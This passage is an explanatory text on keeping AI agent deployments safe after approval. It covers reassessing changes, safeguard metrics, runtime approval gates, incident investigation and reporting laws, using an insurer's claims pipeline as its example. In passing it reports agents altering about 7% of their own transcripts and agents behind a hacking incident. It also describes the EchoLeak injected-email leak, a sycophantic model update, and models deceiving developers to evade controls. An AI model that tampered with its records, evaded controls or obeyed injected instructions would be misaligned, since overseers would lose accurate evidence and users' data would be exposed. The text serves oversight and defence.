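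The criticism is a good reason to distrust a safety case that its writers prepared alone, shortly before a launch, but a weaker reason to do without safety cases. A company that only collected evidence would still have to decide whether it was sufficient, and others would find the company's reasons harder to check. The insurer's table at least showed readers how much depended on one manager. A dissenter from outside the claims department might next examine the assumption that every payment passes through the harness. If someone in finance can still pay a claim by logging in to the bank directly, the $80,000 limit does not apply to that payment.

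## Keeping the assessment valid after deployment

The safety case for the insurer in our example depends on every claim payment passing through the harness. This could stop being true three months after the insurer approves the pipeline, if a manager gives the finance team a bank login to pay claims during an outage. The insurer needs a way to notice such changes and work out which of its conclusions depended on the old arrangement.

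### Which changes require which work

A new model, tool, permission, partner agent or pattern of use can each undermine a different part of the assessment. In the claims pipeline, the links might look like this:

| Change | Conclusion that may no longer hold | Work to redo |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model behind the assessment agent | How often the agents miss bad claims, separately and together | Rerun both agents on known bad claims, then repeat the workflow tests |
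| The payment agent gets a tool for issuing refunds | What the agents can reach | Update the inventory, look for unsafe refund commands, and write and test limits on them |
| The finance team gets a bank login | Every payment passes through the harness | Redraw the control structure, then close the new route or apply the limit to it |
| A repair shop starts to send invoices through its own agent | Who can act on a hazard | Assign the link to a governance tier, label the data as untrusted, and test the agents together |
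| The share of claims without an invoice triples | The expected number of overpayments | Recalculate the failure rate and the reviewers' workload for the new mix |

The insurer can handle each change in the same order:

1. Record what changed, when, and who approved it.
2. Find every claim, assumption and test result in the safety case that depends on the changed part, and mark it as out of date.
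3. Follow the control structure outwards from the changed part, because a conclusion may depend on it without mentioning it.
4. Decide what the pipeline may do in the meantime, such as continuing with the old model.
5. Redo the marked work before allowing the change to take full effect.

The third step would matter if the supplier replaced the model. The model does not appear in the evidence about the reviewers, but the reviewers would run out of time if the new model flagged twice as many claims.

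Several small changes can also do harm together. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together contributed to the problem. An assessor should therefore compare a system with the last fully assessed version, as well as with the version before the latest change.

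The supplier may not announce a change, so the insurer could run its 2,000 known bad claims through the assessment agent every week. If the agent usually misses 5% of them, or 100, the weekly count would normally vary by chance between about 80 and 120. If it missed 160 one week, the insurer would have good reason to call the supplier.

Some reassessments should happen on a fixed schedule, because a system can drift gradually without any single change that someone would think to record. METR (2026) considers periodic risk assessments of a whole company much more promising for detecting misalignment than the current standard of assessing one model when the company releases it publicly.

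### Measuring whether the safeguards still work

Between assessments, the insurer can monitor the safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues suggest measuring several things that can't be found in a policy document: the time from an alert to an intervention, the share of activity that monitoring covers, the amount of agents' work relative to reviewers' capacity, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the number and age of exceptions to permissions and sandboxes.

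The time from alert to intervention doesn't include how long the fault ran before the alert. If the operations manager stops payments ten minutes after receiving the half-hourly report, the insurer would record ten minutes, although the fault could have been running for 40. The insurer should record the time from the start of the fault as well as the time from the alert, and look at the slowest responses as well as the average. If 19 responses take five minutes and one takes three hours, the average is still under 14 minutes.

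To measure coverage, the insurer needs a count from outside the monitored system. The harness's log cannot show payments that bypass the harness, so the insurer should compare it with the bank's statement. If the log contains 9,800 claim payments and the statement contains 10,000, coverage is 98%. The spending limit did not apply to the missing 200, which may be the payments that the finance team made directly.

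Reviewer load is the number of claims that need checking divided by the number the team can check. For large claims alone, it starts at 3,000 / 4,000, or 75%. Suppose the insurer sets a warning at 90%, which corresponds to 12,000 claims a month. If claims grow 5% a month, the warning would come after four months, leaving about two months to hire more reviewers.

Raising the review limit also reduces the load, but it makes the system less safe. The insurer should therefore read this figure alongside a regular check in which a senior reviewer revalues a sample of settled claims from the original documents, including claims that no person checked the first time.

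The age of exceptions is at least as informative as their number. Ten exceptions from the past two days may reflect a busy week, but ten that are eight months old mean the insurer no longer follows its written policy. If every exception has an expiry date, each one lapses unless someone decides to keep it.

### Publishing totals and giving auditors the details

Such detailed figures could help an attacker, for example by revealing which activities nobody monitors. Carlucci and colleagues therefore propose that AI companies publish aggregated or redacted figures in their safety reports and give the full operational data confidentially to a designated auditor, which could be a national AI safety institute or a private organisation under contract. They find that current regulation does not generally require companies to disclose this data to anyone.

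With the full data, an auditor could find the three-hour response that a reassuring average obscures. The auditor could also check whether a company had improved its figures without improving safety, perhaps by closing alerts before anyone investigated them.

Attackers can also target auditors. METR (2026) sorts the information it holds into four levels of sensitivity, from published results up to details of companies' training methods, release plans and internal incidents. METR reports that in 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its public-facing infrastructure. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company can reduce the risk by having auditors examine the most sensitive records on its premises, but this also gives the company more influence over how long they can look.

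### Letting current evidence decide what an agent may do

Periodic checks may come too late for an agent that acts every few minutes. Runtime assurance means checking, while the agent is working, that it still has the properties its testers confirmed. An agent with memory can lose those properties even if nobody alters the system, so its operator can save copies of the memory at intervals and restore an earlier one if the agent's behaviour changes. The program that checks for such changes should run separately from the agent and not rely on the agent's reports.

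Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes a Runtime Assurance Contract, a set of rules that uses current evidence to decide whether an agent may take a consequential action. Before each such action, the system checks a set of mandatory gates. The action can go ahead only if

δ = act, and gᵢ = 1 for every gate i that applies,

where δ is the next step that the policy selects and gᵢ is 1 if the gate passes, 0 if it fails and ⊥ if the result is unknown. An unknown result blocks the action just as a failure does. For the insurer, the gates might work like this:

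| Gate | What it requires | Illustrative failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | The policy allows the action, or a required review has approved it | Nobody has approved a $2,400 payment |
| Context | The necessary information is fresh and traceable | The policy record is out of date |
| Evidence | The record of the event is complete and its sources are valid | The case file does not show where the amount came from |
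| Eligibility | The component is suitable for this task in its present version | The assessment agent has a new model that nobody has tested |
| Supervision | A qualified reviewer can respond before the deadline | The review queue is too long |
| Resolution | No earlier failure remains unresolved | The bank has not confirmed whether the last attempt succeeded |

If a gate fails, the system may try again a limited number of times, switch to another component, ask a person, wait or stop. If no reviewer is available for a required review, it has to wait or stop, and it can never treat the lack of an answer as approval.

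Approvals can also lapse, because each one applies only to particular versions of the context, rules, component, input and output. If a reviewer approves a payment of $2,400 and the assessment agent then changes the amount to $2,900, the approval no longer counts. An approval remains valid after the reviewer goes home if nothing has changed.

The gates are an alternative to adding up risk scores, which can let low scores offset a serious danger. Zabolotnii cites a software vendor's introductory example, which quarantines a message if a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. The probability that the message asks for a password or other credential has a weight of 0.45. A message with a 0.85 probability of doing so but no other warning sign scores only 0.45 × 0.85 ≈ 0.38, so it gets through.

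Zabolotnii compared the two approaches on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to change a file. Half of the proposed changes contained a fault, and the other half were matching harmless changes. With the vendor's weights and threshold, the score let through 56 of the 63 changes that should have been blocked outright, while the gates let through none. The gates initially missed 7 of the 24 other changes that needed a reviewer, and Zabolotnii then improved the checks to catch them. However, a score with a low enough threshold did as well as the gates on every case. If the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, any single warning sign is enough to block an action.

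A harder test used 124 cases that a model from another company had written without seeing the gates. The gates let through 35 of the 79 faults. After Zabolotnii excluded faults that the checks were never meant to catch and corrected two errors in the test set-up, the gates let through 16 of 62, about a quarter. If a detector misses a fault, neither a gate nor a score that relies on that detector can stop it.

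Zabolotnii also wrote 18 sequences of events to test what happens when evidence lapses. The full contract handled all 18 as specified, while a version that let checks and approvals survive changes in context or policy handled only 13. These results show that the program follows its rules, but not that the rules are right. In a final set of 24 invented episodes, a separately written program that followed the same policy did exactly as well as the contract.

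Nobody has tested the contract in a real deployment. Refusing to act can also cause harm, for example by delaying medical care, and Zabolotnii did not measure that harm. The insurer could still adopt the rule that approvals lapse, because it is simple to enforce and prevents an easy mistake.

### Investigating an incident

Suppose the insurer pays $1,400 to a thief's account even though the harness should have held payments to account numbers taken from uploaded documents. To learn why, the insurer could use Ezell and colleagues' framework, which sorts the causes of agent incidents into three kinds.

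System factors are present whenever people use the agent, and include its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the standing instructions and the software around the model. That software might, for instance, fail to label numbers that come from photographs. Contextual factors belong to the particular task, its tools and its information, such as the altered invoice. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. For example, the payment agent might overlook that the account is new. The word "cognitive" does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

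An incident can have causes of all three kinds, and each suggests a different correction. The insurer could repair the labelling, reject photographed invoices or change the agent's instructions. Unlike the aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as a model, the framework has no separate category for supervision, so an investigator should also return to the control structure and check whether an overworked reviewer approved the payment.

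The investigator needs three groups of records:

| Records | Contents | What they help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, outside text, the model's written reasoning, outputs and actions, with times and identifiers, for every component | What the agent received and did |
| System documentation and access | Exact versions and settings, training methods, change history, and a way to run the model | Whether a recent change contributed, and whether the failure happens again |
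| Tool information | Versions, permissions, errors, and the tool's state before and after | Whether something outside the model caused the failure |

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for these records with EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public information shows that the surrounding software did not filter out the instructions, but not whether the model mistook them for a request from the user or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but outsiders would need the logs and the model's reasoning to judge whether the fix was adequate.

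A transcript of the agent's session may not be enough either. It can leave out the state of a tool, such as a setting the user accepted in an earlier session. The agent's written reasoning may not reflect why it acted as it did, and the agent may have changed the record. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts from the Hugging Face incident and found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of them.

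Even an accurate transcript may show a harmful action but not its cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating models' behaviour, points out that a model may do something bad for benign reasons, and that researchers who looked more closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. Investigators can test an explanation by replaying the run with one thing changed, if they still have access to the model and its environment.

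The records also have to exist when someone discovers the problem. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing by default. If the insurer relied on a supplier's 30-day logs and audited claims once a year, most of the evidence would be gone by the time of the audit. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, for example when agents can make purchases. But the insurer's logs contain medical and financial details, so keeping them longer increases the harm from a breach. The insurer could share redacted extracts in an incident report and release the full logs only to investigators who need them.

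### Access for independent investigators

After the Hugging Face incident, METR called on AI companies to log cases of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 incidents in a report on agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

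An investigation would first establish what the agents did, which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived anyone, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. It would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned remedy would work. METR says this may require researchers to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They would learn more by removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

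Wijk and colleagues had much less time and access, and their remit did not include training. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate, and said that even its own researchers could not run the main model. The investigators planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data, which led them to revise their findings substantially. Until the third visit, they thought the name of one of the most important agents referred to a phase of a project. A company that allowed only the first visit could have received a less accurate report without deliberately hiding anything.

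### Duties to monitor and report

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor its performance for as long as it is in use, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. Providers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them. But these duties depend on the Act's high-risk rules, which the EU has postponed. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

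Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission's powers to enforce this duty began a year later. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also commit to monitoring their models after release and sending a first report on a serious incident within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

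California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

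These laws leave out much of what can go wrong with agents. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but does not mention claims handling, and SB 53 does not apply to a company that only uses someone else's model. An insurer that underpaid a thousand claims by $50 each would probably not have to report it under either law. Under SB 53, most reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody has reported any injuries from the Hugging Face attack, so a duty to report it would probably have depended on that exception.

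A reporting duty also works only if somebody notices the incident and knows whose agents caused it. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public learned of that summer's hacking incidents only because the companies involved disclosed them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them. This is slightly too strong, since Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. But a victim may not be able to identify the attacker, and a claimant who is underpaid by $50 may never find out.
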